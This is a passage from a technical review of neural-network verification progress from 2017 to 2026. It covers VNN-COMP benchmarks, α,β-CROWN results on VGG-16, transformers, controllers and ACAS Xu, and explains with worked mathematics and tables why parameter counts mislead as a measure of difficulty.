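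Widening the network more than doubled the timeout rate at 2/255 but hardly changed it at 8/255, probably because of how the networks were trained. Kaulen used MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted sum of the loss on attacked images and an upper bound on the loss over the whole region, computed with interval arithmetic. At a large radius, interval bounds are so loose that training has to suppress most unstable neurons to get any proofs, so a wider network has few more of them. At a small radius, training can put less weight on the bounds, so a wider network can use its extra neurons to gain accuracy, which makes it harder to verify. This explanation is untested because Ladner and colleagues do not report the loss weights or the numbers of unstable neurons.

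For the competition, Kaulen picked ten instances per network based on α,β-CROWN's earlier running times. It had solved two in at most 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds, and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 instances (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, and Vibecheck decided 33 instances. α,β-CROWN's 63% depends heavily on the selection, since it had already timed out on 18 of the 60 instances with a longer time limit. On the unfiltered test images, it had decided 95%.

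### Easier proofs and lower accuracy

Certified training keeps a network's bounds tight, which makes larger networks verifiable. On ResNet8-A from the previous section, which had only adversarial training, MN-BaB proved 33% of the images that withstood the attack. By the rough estimate above, α,β-CROWN proves about 94% of such images at the same radius, 1/255, on the two CIFAR-100 networks, one of which has 25 times as many ReLUs. Part of the difference comes from the verifier, which is four years newer, but the improvements that Zhou and colleagues measured are much too small to explain all of it.

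The α,β-CROWN team tried several ways of training its networks. Training only on certified bounds gave low accuracy and networks that interval arithmetic alone could easily verify. Adversarial training alone gave networks that the team could not verify. It therefore combined an adversarial loss with a loss from certified bounds, weighted 0.05 to 0.95 for the medium CIFAR-100 network and 0.01 to 0.99 for the other two. Interval arithmetic can't verify the resulting networks directly, but with a strong verifier the team could prove more images robust than on networks trained only on certified bounds. A better verifier thus allows less restrictive training, so some of the progress in verification has led to more accurate networks instead of larger ones.

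On CIFAR-10, both the share of images proven robust and network accuracy have risen since 2018. At a radius of 2/255, Xiao and colleagues proved 45.93% of the images robust on a network with 61.12% accuracy, while Kaulen's narrower network has 66.04% proven robust and 83.54% accuracy. At 8/255, the proven share rose from 20.27% to 35.49% and accuracy from 40.45% to 57.19%.

The remaining loss of accuracy depends on the radius. Ordinarily trained classifiers correctly label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. The networks in Kaulen's benchmark are roughly ten percentage points less accurate at 2/255 and more than thirty points less accurate at 8/255. Some of this loss comes with robustness in general, since adversarial training lowers accuracy too. But ResNet6-B, which Ferrari and colleagues trained against attacks at 8/255, still had 79% accuracy on their 100 test images. This is about 20 points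 higher than Kaulen's network, which suggests that much of the loss at the larger radius comes from making robustness provable, although the two networks have different architectures.

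## 2022 to 2026: a 138-million-parameter ImageNet network under small perturbations

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, while the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have at most 3.8 million. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman published this image classifier in 2014. It sorts photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Stanley Bak proposed it for VNN-COMP 2022 to see whether verifiers could handle a much larger network. However, some of his properties let only one pixel change, and the difficulty of proving such a property depends little on the number of parameters.

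### Where the parameters and the ReLUs are

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. A max-pooling layer after each block halves the height and width of the image. The counts below follow from the standard layer sizes.

| Layers | Size of each layer's output | ReLUs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, two convolutions | 224 × 224 × 64 | 6,422,528 | 38,720 |
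| Block 2, two convolutions | 112 × 112 × 128 | 3,211,264 | 221,440 |
| Block 3, three convolutions | 56 × 56 × 256 | 2,408,448 | 1,475,328 |
| Block 4, three convolutions | 28 × 28 × 512 | 1,204,224 | 5,899,776 |
| Block 5, three convolutions | 14 × 14 × 512 | 301,056 | 7,079,424 |
| Two fully connected layers | 4,096 | 8,192 | 119,545,856 |
| Output layer | 1,000 | 0 | 4,097,000 |
| Total | | 13,555,712 | 138,357,544 |

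The network therefore has about 13.6 million ReLUs, 47 times as many as the large CIFAR-100 network. Its max-pooling layers also take the largest of four values in 1.5 million places. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), each four-value maximum is equivalent to three ReLUs, which brings the total to about 18 million.

The parameters and the ReLUs are mostly in different parts of the network. The first block has 47% of the ReLUs and 0.03% of the parameters, while the two hidden fully connected layers have 86% of the parameters and 0.06% of the ReLUs. If those two layers had 100 neurons each instead of 4,096, the network would have 17 million parameters but still 13.5 million ReLUs.

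### Eighteen properties

According to Ladner and colleagues, the properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). A random seed determines which pixels may change. The 18 instances have a combined time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. The benchmark's description doesn't give the radii or the number of pixels that may change in each property, so the results don't show how quickly verification gets harder as more pixels vary.

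Müller and colleagues report that in 2022 the tools together proved 14 of the properties, found counterexamples to two and left two open. The most successful tool decided 15 properties. It took less than 8 seconds on seven of them, between 14 and 72 seconds on five, and 164, 857 and 1,003 seconds on the other three. Its slowest proof took about 130 times as long as its fastest, on the same network. Another tool took 1.7 seconds on the first property but decided only six in total.

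In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. No tool found a counterexample. (Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark in the regular track in one table and in the extended track in another, but they report its results under the regular track.)

The increase from 14 proofs to 18 is an imprecise measure of progress. A property with a valid counterexample can't also have a valid proof, so the two refutations of 2022 need an explanation. The organisers may have drawn different pixels with a new seed. Competitions before 2026 also accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small fixed tolerance, whereas the input must now lie exactly within the permitted region. When the radius is very small, even a slight tolerance could allow an accepted counterexample to a true property. Only one tool found one of the two refutations, and it was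 also penalised for wrong answers on four other VGG-16 instances.

### Why a small change leaves most of the network fixed

Each convolution in VGG-16 combines the values in a 3 × 3 window. Changing one pixel can therefore affect only a 3 × 3 patch of the first layer's output and a 5 × 5 patch of the second layer's output. Pooling shrinks the patch to 3 × 3, and the next two convolutions widen it to 7 × 7. By the last convolution, the patch can be 13 positions wide in a layer 14 positions wide.

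Most of the ReLUs are in the early layers, where the change stays local. One pixel can affect at most 418,688 ReLUs, or 3% of the total, counting the largest possible patches and all 8,192 fully connected ReLUs. The other 97% have a fixed input throughout the region, so they need no bounds.

Most of the affected ReLUs are also likely to be stable if the permitted change is small, because few of them will have an input close enough to zero to change sign. Suppose that every ReLU is stable and that every pooling operation always picks the same one of its four values. The network is then a single linear function over the region. If m is the margin by which the correct class beats a given wrong class on the original image, and gᵢ is the slope of that margin with respect to input i, the smallest margin within radius ε is

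m − ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|),

where d is the number of inputs that vary. A verifier can compute the slopes with one forward and one backward pass per wrong class. A forward pass of VGG-16 takes about 15 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU finishes in a fraction of a second. In this case 138 million parameters cause no difficulty.

Even with some unstable neurons, a property with very few inputs remains manageable. If only one colour value of one pixel varies, the input moves along a line. The change reaches 576 ReLUs in the first layer, and each switches at most once along that line, so together they divide it into at most 577 pieces. If the 576 neurons were independent, they would allow 2^576 combinations of on and off states. Later layers can divide the pieces further, but a verifier can split the line into short segments.

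When all 150,528 input values vary, however, the change reaches every ReLU, and even a tiny share of unstable ReLUs makes the problem hard. If 0.1% of VGG-16's ReLUs were unstable, there would be 13,556 of them, seven times as many as in the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. The number in that network was 1.8% of its ReLUs, but would be only 0.014% of VGG-16's.

### When memory runs out

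The cost also depends on how the verifier represents the region. Two tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, nnenum and NNV, use a representation called an ImageStar. It describes a set of images as

c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_dv_d,

where c is the original image, each vᵢ is an image that marks one direction of change, and the weights aᵢ satisfy linear constraints such as |aᵢ| ≤ ε. A convolution is a linear operation, so the tool applies it to c and to each vᵢ separately, adding the bias only to c. The result describes the layer's possible outputs exactly.

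Stable ReLUs are just as easy, because the tool either leaves the corresponding value in every image unchanged or sets it to zero. For an unstable ReLU, an exact method splits the set in two and adds a constraint to each half. An approximate method keeps one set but adds another weight, with its own image, to cover the ReLU's possible outputs. After u such additions, the tool has to store 1 + d + u images, each the size of the current layer.

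In VGG-16's first layer, one such image has 3.2 million values and takes up 12.8 megabytes at four bytes per value. The following estimates leave out any images added for unstable neurons.

| Pixels that vary | Input values | Memory for the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 51 MB |
| 100 | 300 | 3.9 GB |
| 50,176 (all) | 150,528 | 1.9 TB |

The competition's largest GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory and its largest CPU machine has 256. The 1.9 terabytes in the last row exceeds both, but most of the stored values are zeros, because each input affects only 576 values in the first layer. Storing only the non-zero values would take about 350 megabytes, plus the space needed to record their positions. For 2026, the nnenum team made a change of this kind to how the tool handles convolutions, so that it uses less memory.

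This saving shrinks as the change spreads through the network. By the last convolution, one input can affect 86,528 of the layer's 100,352 values, so few zeros are left to omit. Storing all 150,528 directions at that layer would take about 60 gigabytes, again before counting unstable neurons. Both nnenum and NNV entered the VGG-16 benchmark in 2026, but neither appears in its results. Ladner and colleagues omit tools that timed out on every instance.

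Bound propagation, the main method in α,β-CROWN, needs the same amount of memory whether one pixel varies or all of them do. It works backwards from the output, carrying one set of coefficients for each quantity it needs to bound. Bounding the final margins against 999 wrong classes takes 999 sets, or about 13 gigabytes at the widest layer if the program stores every coefficient and processes all the classes together. Processing them in smaller batches takes less memory.

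The number of varied inputs matters indirectly, because it affects the bounds on the hidden neurons. Each neuron that interval arithmetic cannot show to be stable needs its own set of coefficients, so a wider input region takes more memory or more batches. Branch and bound then adds computation for every case it examines.

### Lattice networks with 67 million parameters and two inputs

The competition has other networks with many parameters whose properties allow only a few inputs to vary. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed a set of two-level lattice networks, which compute

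f(x) = max over j of (min over i in Sⱼ of (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Each wᵢ·x + bᵢ is a linear function of the two inputs, and each set Sⱼ selects some of these functions. The largest networks have 64 linear functions and 64 sets. Each function has three parameters, so you can describe such a network completely with 192 numbers and a list of the functions in each set. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) explains that many tools accept only fully connected networks. Ferlez therefore stacked the separate computations into large matrices mostly filled with zeros, which gave the competition version up to 67 million parameters.

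This structure makes some exact proofs very easy. To determine whether f can exceed a limit, a specialised program checks whether all the linear functions in any one set Sⱼ can exceed it at the same point. That requires at most 64 linear programs, each with two variables. General-purpose tools don't use this shortcut, and Ferlez proposed the benchmark to compare them with specialised ones. On one instance in 2022, the successful tools took between 0.15 and 156 seconds.

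By 2026, five tools decided all 32 instances. Four of them proved that the property holds in 20 and found counterexamples in the other 12. The fifth, SobolBox, samples the input region, optimises from the most promising points and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Such a report is not a proof, but all 32 of SobolBox's answers were correct. The instances have only two inputs, so sampling can cover the region densely enough to be a good guide to whether the property holds. SobolBox cannot do this for a whole ImageNet image, because its sampling method is limited to 21,201 inputs.

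### Image generators with five inputs

A group at Stony Brook University proposed networks that generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance. Each network to be verified combines a generator, which makes an image from the distance and four random numbers that control the surroundings, with a discriminator, which estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance when all five inputs vary within small ranges. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some use transformers.

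In 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided 20 of the 21 instances: they proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. α,β-CROWN found most of its counterexamples in under a second, while its proofs took from about 6 seconds to two minutes or more. SobolBox gave two wrong answers on these instances, so sampling was already less reliable with five inputs than with two.

The generated images have up to 64 × 64 pixels. Every pixel can change, but they all depend on the same five numbers, so the images form a very small part of the space of possible pixel changes. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, not arbitrary changes to the pixels of those images.

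### What "ImageNet-scale verification" means

Complete verifiers can now process a standard ImageNet architecture with 13.6 million ReLUs and prove some properties of it within minutes. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the set, including at least one in which all 150,528 input values vary.

The VGG-16 results don't show that verifiers can measure how robust an ImageNet classifier is. That measurement needs a fixed radius and a representative sample of images. Konstantin Kaulen used such a sample when he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 unfiltered test images per network before selecting his benchmark instances. When every pixel can change, ordinarily trained ImageNet classifiers usually have counterexamples even at a radius of 1/255, so the property proven over the whole image probably has a much smaller radius. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and at 20 minutes per image one machine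 would need almost two years to check them all.

Sorting the 2026 benchmarks by parameters also shows how misleading that number can be. The table gives the share of instances that α,β-CROWN decided.

| Largest network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Image generator | 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 (95%) |
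| Two-level lattice | 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 (89%) |
| Vision transformer | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 (62%) |

The three largest networks have the highest shares and the smallest has the lowest. This is partly because the α,β-CROWN team removed easy images from the last three benchmarks, and because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. But this order would be very surprising if the number of parameters were the main obstacle. A growth curve that jumps from 3.8 million parameters to 138 million would mostly reflect a change in the kind of property being verified.

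## 2023 to 2026: transformers, controllers and properties other than image robustness

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN decided a smaller share of the vision-transformer instances than of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances, although the transformers are much smaller networks. Transformers contain operations that stay nonlinear no matter how the verifier splits them. Some benchmarks test properties other than image robustness, such as whether a controller keeps a drone stable or whether two networks agree. Verifiers now decide every instance in several of these benchmarks, often on networks with few inputs or only a few thousand parameters.

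### Splitting the range of a smooth function

A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each piece influences the others. It computes a score s for each pair of pieces, then turns one piece's scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

Each attention score is a sum of products whose factors both depend on the input, and the network then multiplies the attention weights by other input-dependent values. Other networks use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but a sigmoid or a product is still curved on any piece, however narrow.

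Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, present GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles such functions. It splits the range of a value at a chosen point and encloses the function between two linear bounds on each side. Take a product xy, with x and y both between 0 and 1. Four linear bounds hold everywhere:

xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x, xy ≤ y.

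At x = y = 0.5, the bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5, although the product is 0.25. Halving the range of x reduces the largest gap between the bounds from 0.5 to 0.25. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same is true of the upper bounds. GenBaB adjusts these weights by gradient ascent, as Xu and colleagues did with the slopes for ReLUs.

Further splits can make the gap as small as one likes, but never zero. Wang and colleagues' completeness proof relies on the verifier running out of ReLUs to split, so it does not apply to smooth functions. If the bounds keep tightening as the pieces shrink, the verifier will still prove any property that holds with some margin after finitely many splits. If the output only just reaches its limit, the verifier may keep splitting forever, as Pulina and Tacchella's program could in 2010. α,β-CROWN can therefore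 decide individual instances on a transformer without being a complete verifier for transformers. In their description for Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers likewise claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

Choosing where to split also becomes harder. For a ReLU only zero makes sense, but a sine wave could be split anywhere. GenBaB picks the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It computes these points in advance for many possible ranges and stores them in a table, and building the table takes between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per network. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates the new bound from linear functions of the input already stored for each neuron.

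Shi and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 1/255, with 100 images per network and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify or an attack could break. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 4 images without splitting. Splitting with a version of the older BaBSR rule, always in the middle, raised this to 9. The new rule for choosing neurons raised it to 56, and choosing the split points as well raised it to 60.

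On networks with four layers of 500 neurons, or at most 2,000 in total, GenBaB verified 22 images with sine activations, 24 with sigmoid and 39 with GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. At the same radius, α,β-CROWN could decide most instances on the far larger CIFAR-100 networks, though those networks had certified training and the ones GenBaB was tested on had only adversarial training.

### Small vision transformers and a reduced object detector

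Shi and colleagues also trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and filtered the images in the same way. The table gives the number of images proven robust at a radius of 1/255.

| Transformer | No splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB | Images left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 attention heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 attention heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
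| 2 layers, 3 attention heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 attention heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242 out of 300, but almost all of the gain came from splitting the ReLUs that these transformers also contain. Splitting the smooth functions as well added only seven proofs. For the transformers in this test, good linear bounds on the softmax and the products therefore mattered more than the ability to split them.

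The competition uses two other transformers, which the α,β-CROWN team made shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them. One has two layers and splits each 32 × 32 image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine step once training ends. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of the images correctly.

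Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "proven" for all 200. This is surprising because ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, far fewer than α,β-CROWN. The filter had removed every image with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly returned "proven" every time would probably get the same score. The α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may not expose such errors. Until another tool confirms ACT's results, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can prove on these networks.

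The same team proposed a reduced version of YOLOv2, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image. It takes a 52 × 52 colour image, divides it into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the image. This is weaker than requiring correct detection, because it allows extra boxes around objects that are not there. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and no tool found a counterexample. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 8. The team had replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, so the result is only weak evidence about detectors of ordinary size.

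For some architectures, verifiers have not yet proved any properties. One set of traffic-sign classifiers replaces ReLU with the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and nobody has determined whether the property holds in the other nine.

### Stability over a whole region

A controller reads the state of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. Engineers can show that a controller brings the system to a target state by finding a Lyapunov function V. It gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl. If π(x) is the controller's action in state x and f gives the next state, the usual condition to verify is

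V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

The two limits mark out a ring around the target. If V falls at every step within the ring, a system that starts there moves inwards.

A toy system shows what a proof requires. Its state has n variables, each between −1 and 1, and its controller halves all of them at every step. Let V(x) = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, with two ReLUs computing each absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The true change in V at each step is −V/2.

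1. With one variable and no splitting, the linear relaxation allows V to be 0 now and 0.5 after the step. The bound on the change is +0.5, which proves nothing.
2. Splitting at x = 0 fixes every ReLU. The change is then exactly −x/2 on the positive side and x/2 on the negative side.
3. At the target itself the change is zero, so V does not strictly fall there. The ring leaves this point out. With c₁ = 0.1, V falls by at least 0.05 at every step and the property holds.
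4. With n variables, each one left unsplit can add up to 0.5 to the bound, so this method needs to split them all. That makes 2ⁿ cases, which is manageable for six variables (64 cases) but not for the thousands of values in an image.

These variables do not interact, so a cleverer proof could treat them one at a time, but a drone's tilt affects its speed and position. Real systems may also need finer pieces. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces would give a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve. Image robustness avoids this growth because the perturbation radius is tiny and most neurons stay stable, meaning they are either always on or always off within it. A controller's stability property covers all the states in a region, so the neurons that let the controller react differently in different states are unstable.

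The competition's benchmark concerns a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of two position variables, its tilt and the rates at which these three change. The networks for the controller, the drone's motion and V together have only 275 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. The time limit averaged just under half a minute per instance. No other tool proved any of the instances. The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping the region after each split, as Zhou and colleagues proposed, more than halves the running time on such problems.

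Each instance covers one randomly chosen ring, so even 68 proofs do not prove stability unless the rings cover the region. A counterexample is a state where V does not decrease, which rules out V as a certificate there but does not mean that the drone crashes. The proofs also apply to a ReLU network that approximates the drone's motion, so extending them to the drone itself would require a bound on the approximation error.

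A related benchmark, cersyve, contains neural safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A certificate is a function h that marks a state as safe when h(x) ≤ 0. The verifier has to show two things for every state in a bounded space:

if h(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint; and if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

The second condition, called forward invariance, ensures that the system never leaves the set marked as safe. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and include the controller and the system's motion. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. For each task, the proposers supply one pre-trained certificate and one that they tuned further. The results would split evenly if all the pre-trained certificates failed and all the tuned ones held, but Ladner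 and colleagues do not break them down this way. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but no proofs, so a proof over the whole state space required splitting even for networks with a few thousand parameters.

### Databases, power grids and sentences

Networks that replace parts of ordinary software often have simple requirements. A learned index predicts where a database stores a record, and the property to verify is that its error stays within a limit over a range of keys. A cardinality estimator predicts how many records a query will return and should be monotone, meaning that a broader query never gets a lower estimate. One benchmark contains both kinds of network, along with networks that choose the quality of a video stream. Its networks have up to 37 million parameters and 308 varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its properties in 2026.

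Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, proposed networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some properties require monotonicity near a given set of readings, with shifts of 5% to 20%. Others require robustness to changes in 2 to 16 readings, or require the estimate to stay in a given range. Seven tools decided all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

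Power-grid operators must decide how much each plant should generate to keep costs lowest, a problem called AC optimal power flow. A neural network can predict a solution quickly, but the prediction may break physical limits. The power on a line depends on products of voltages and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them, so this benchmark needs smooth functions. It adds these formulas to the end of the neural network, so that the output measures how badly a prediction violates the limits on power balance, line flow, generation or voltage. The verifier must show that the violation stays within a tolerance when electricity demand varies.

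Shi and colleagues decided all 23 instances of an early version of the benchmark. An attack found a counterexample to one. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the other 22 without splitting, 21 by splitting only ReLUs, and all 22 with GenBaB. The 2026 version has 69 instances on networks with up to 680,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of them and found counterexamples to six, leaving one undecided. The proposers had chosen the tolerances so that a simple gradient attack with a fixed random seed would find no violation.

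The sentence classifiers have only 128 ReLUs each. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other detects requests for medical advice. Each classifier's input is 30 numbers derived from the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers produced by a language model called Sentence-BERT. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variants.

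α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances within 20 seconds each, but 662 of the properties were false. A counterexample here is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. A proof covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the box, but it does not guarantee that a new rephrasing will land there. That depends on Sentence-BERT, which nobody verified. The result therefore concerns about 4,000 parameters at the end of a much larger language system.

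### Comparing two networks or two inputs

Monotonicity compares the outputs for two inputs, which the competition's standard property format could not express directly until 2026. That format, VNN-LIB 1.0, could describe only one run of one network, so proposers had to build anything more complicated into the network file. The power-flow team did this with its trigonometric functions. The proposers of another benchmark, which checks an aircraft taxiing controller against a simpler linear model, added a connection that copies the inputs to the output so that the property could refer to both. In VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, a property can relate the inputs and outputs of several networks, or of several runs of one network. The new version also permits nonlinear operations and has a formal grammar, which 1.0 lacked. Every benchmark in the regular track has a 2.0 version, and four in the extended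 track exist only in 2.0.

Two of those four use ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues had verified one run at a time. The organisers had not yet published descriptions of either benchmark, but their names suggest the general form. An "isomorphic" property would compare two networks f and g that should behave alike:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region.

A "monotonic" property would compare two runs of one network, requiring f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ ≥ x in a chosen input. With networks of the original size, both kinds of property involve 600 ReLUs instead of 300.

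α,β-CROWN decided all 50 isomorphic instances, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. PyRAT proved 40, and Vibecheck decided 38. All 50 monotonic properties were false, and four tools found every counterexample. Perfect scores on the monotonic set therefore show that tools can search for a pair of inputs, but not that they can prove monotonicity on such a network.

On the non-linear cruise-control benchmark, also available only in the new format, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the 50 instances. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received both answers. The organisers penalised none of the three tools. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that meets the output condition only to within 0.0001 earns points without overturning another tool's proof, which could explain the disagreement.

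Properties that compare two runs of a network are hard to prove if the verifier bounds each run separately. In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.1), with x between −1 and 1, the output ranges from −0.3 to 0.6. If two inputs differ by at most 0.01, a verifier that uses only this range can conclude that the outputs differ by at most 0.9. A verifier that tracks the difference through the network can use the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The first neuron then contributes at most 0.01 and the second at most 0.02, for a total of 0.03, compared with a true maximum of 0.01.

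*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to global robustness, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Requiring every such pair to get the same class would almost always fail, because a classifier that uses more than one class generally has close inputs on either side of a decision boundary. The paper therefore requires the same class only when both inputs are classified confidently. Earlier verifiers for confidence-based global robustness reached networks with 15 ReLUs. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or with six layers of 50, the shape of an ACAS Xu network, and up to 561 inputs. It approximates unstable neurons, so these sizes are not directly comparable with those that complete verifiers have reached.

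### Results by architecture and property

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2026. It omits the size of the YOLO network because the published entry is probably a copying error. That entry gives at most 308 varying inputs, the same as for the database networks. The networks in the ACAS Xu comparisons are assumed to be the original size.

| Networks | Property | Largest network (parameters) | Inputs that vary | Proofs + counterexamples | Share decided |
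|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Image robustness at 1/255 | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 + 0 | 62% of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with sign functions | Image robustness | 1.8 million | up to 12,288 | 0 + 36 | 80% of 45 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | One box keeps the object | – | up to 8,112 | 66 + 0 | 92% of 72 |
| Power-flow predictors | Violations of limits stay small | 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 + 6 | 99% of 69 |
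| Database and video-streaming networks | Error limits and monotonicity | 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 + 0 | 100% of 194 |
| Component-life estimators | Robustness, monotonicity and output range | 262,000 | up to 800 | 45 + 17 | 100% of 62 |
| Sentence classifiers | Same class throughout a box of embeddings | 4,000 | 30 | 418 + 662 | 100% of 1,080 |
| Drone controller | Lyapunov stability | 275 | 6 | 68 + 12 | 100% of 80 |
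| Safety certificates | Safety and forward invariance | 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 + 6 | 100% of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, isomorphic | Comparison of two networks | 13,000 each | up to 10 | 46 + 4 | 100% of 50 |
| ACAS Xu, monotonic | Comparison of two inputs | 13,000 | up to 10 | 0 + 50 | 100% of 50 |

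## Speedups and wrong answers on the same tests, 2017 to 2026

The networks, properties and time limits have changed often since 2017, so growth in the record reflects both better verifiers and different problems. Verification of the ten ACAS Xu properties, which have hardly changed, has become hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster. Gains on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers have been much smaller. These comparisons are valid only if the tools' answers are right, and in 2026 the competition penalised eight of its thirteen tools for wrong or unsupported answers.

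### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

In 2017, Reluplex decided 166 of 171 instances in about ten days of computing. The competition has 186 instances because it checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers limited each instance to 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 instances in 2026, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

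| Year | Verifier | Instances | Limit per instance | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | 171 | at least 50 hours | 97% |
| 2020 | Reluplex, run again by Bunel and colleagues | 188 | 2 hours | 79.3% |
| 2020 | Bunel and colleagues' input-splitting verifier | 188 | 1 hour | 98.4% |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |

Most of the progress doesn't show in the share of instances decided, because Reluplex already decided 97% when it had days to run. The next table compares the average time per decided instance for Reluplex in 2017 and PyRAT in 2026. The 2026 figures come from adding up the times that Ladner and colleagues list for each instance.

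| Property | Reluplex, seconds | PyRAT, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,700 | 1.6 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 2,300 | 2.2 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 670 | 1.2 | 570 |
| 4 | 300 | 1.1 | 280 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 3.2 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 180,000 | 10.3 | 17,000 |
| 7 | undecided | 1.8 | – |
| 8 | 40,000 | 1.4 | 28,000 |
| 9 | 101,000 | 2.1 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 12,000 |

PyRAT took about 290 seconds for all 186 instances, and the slowest instance took 25 seconds. Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, but seven of the thirteen tools did not find one, so the violation isn't obvious.

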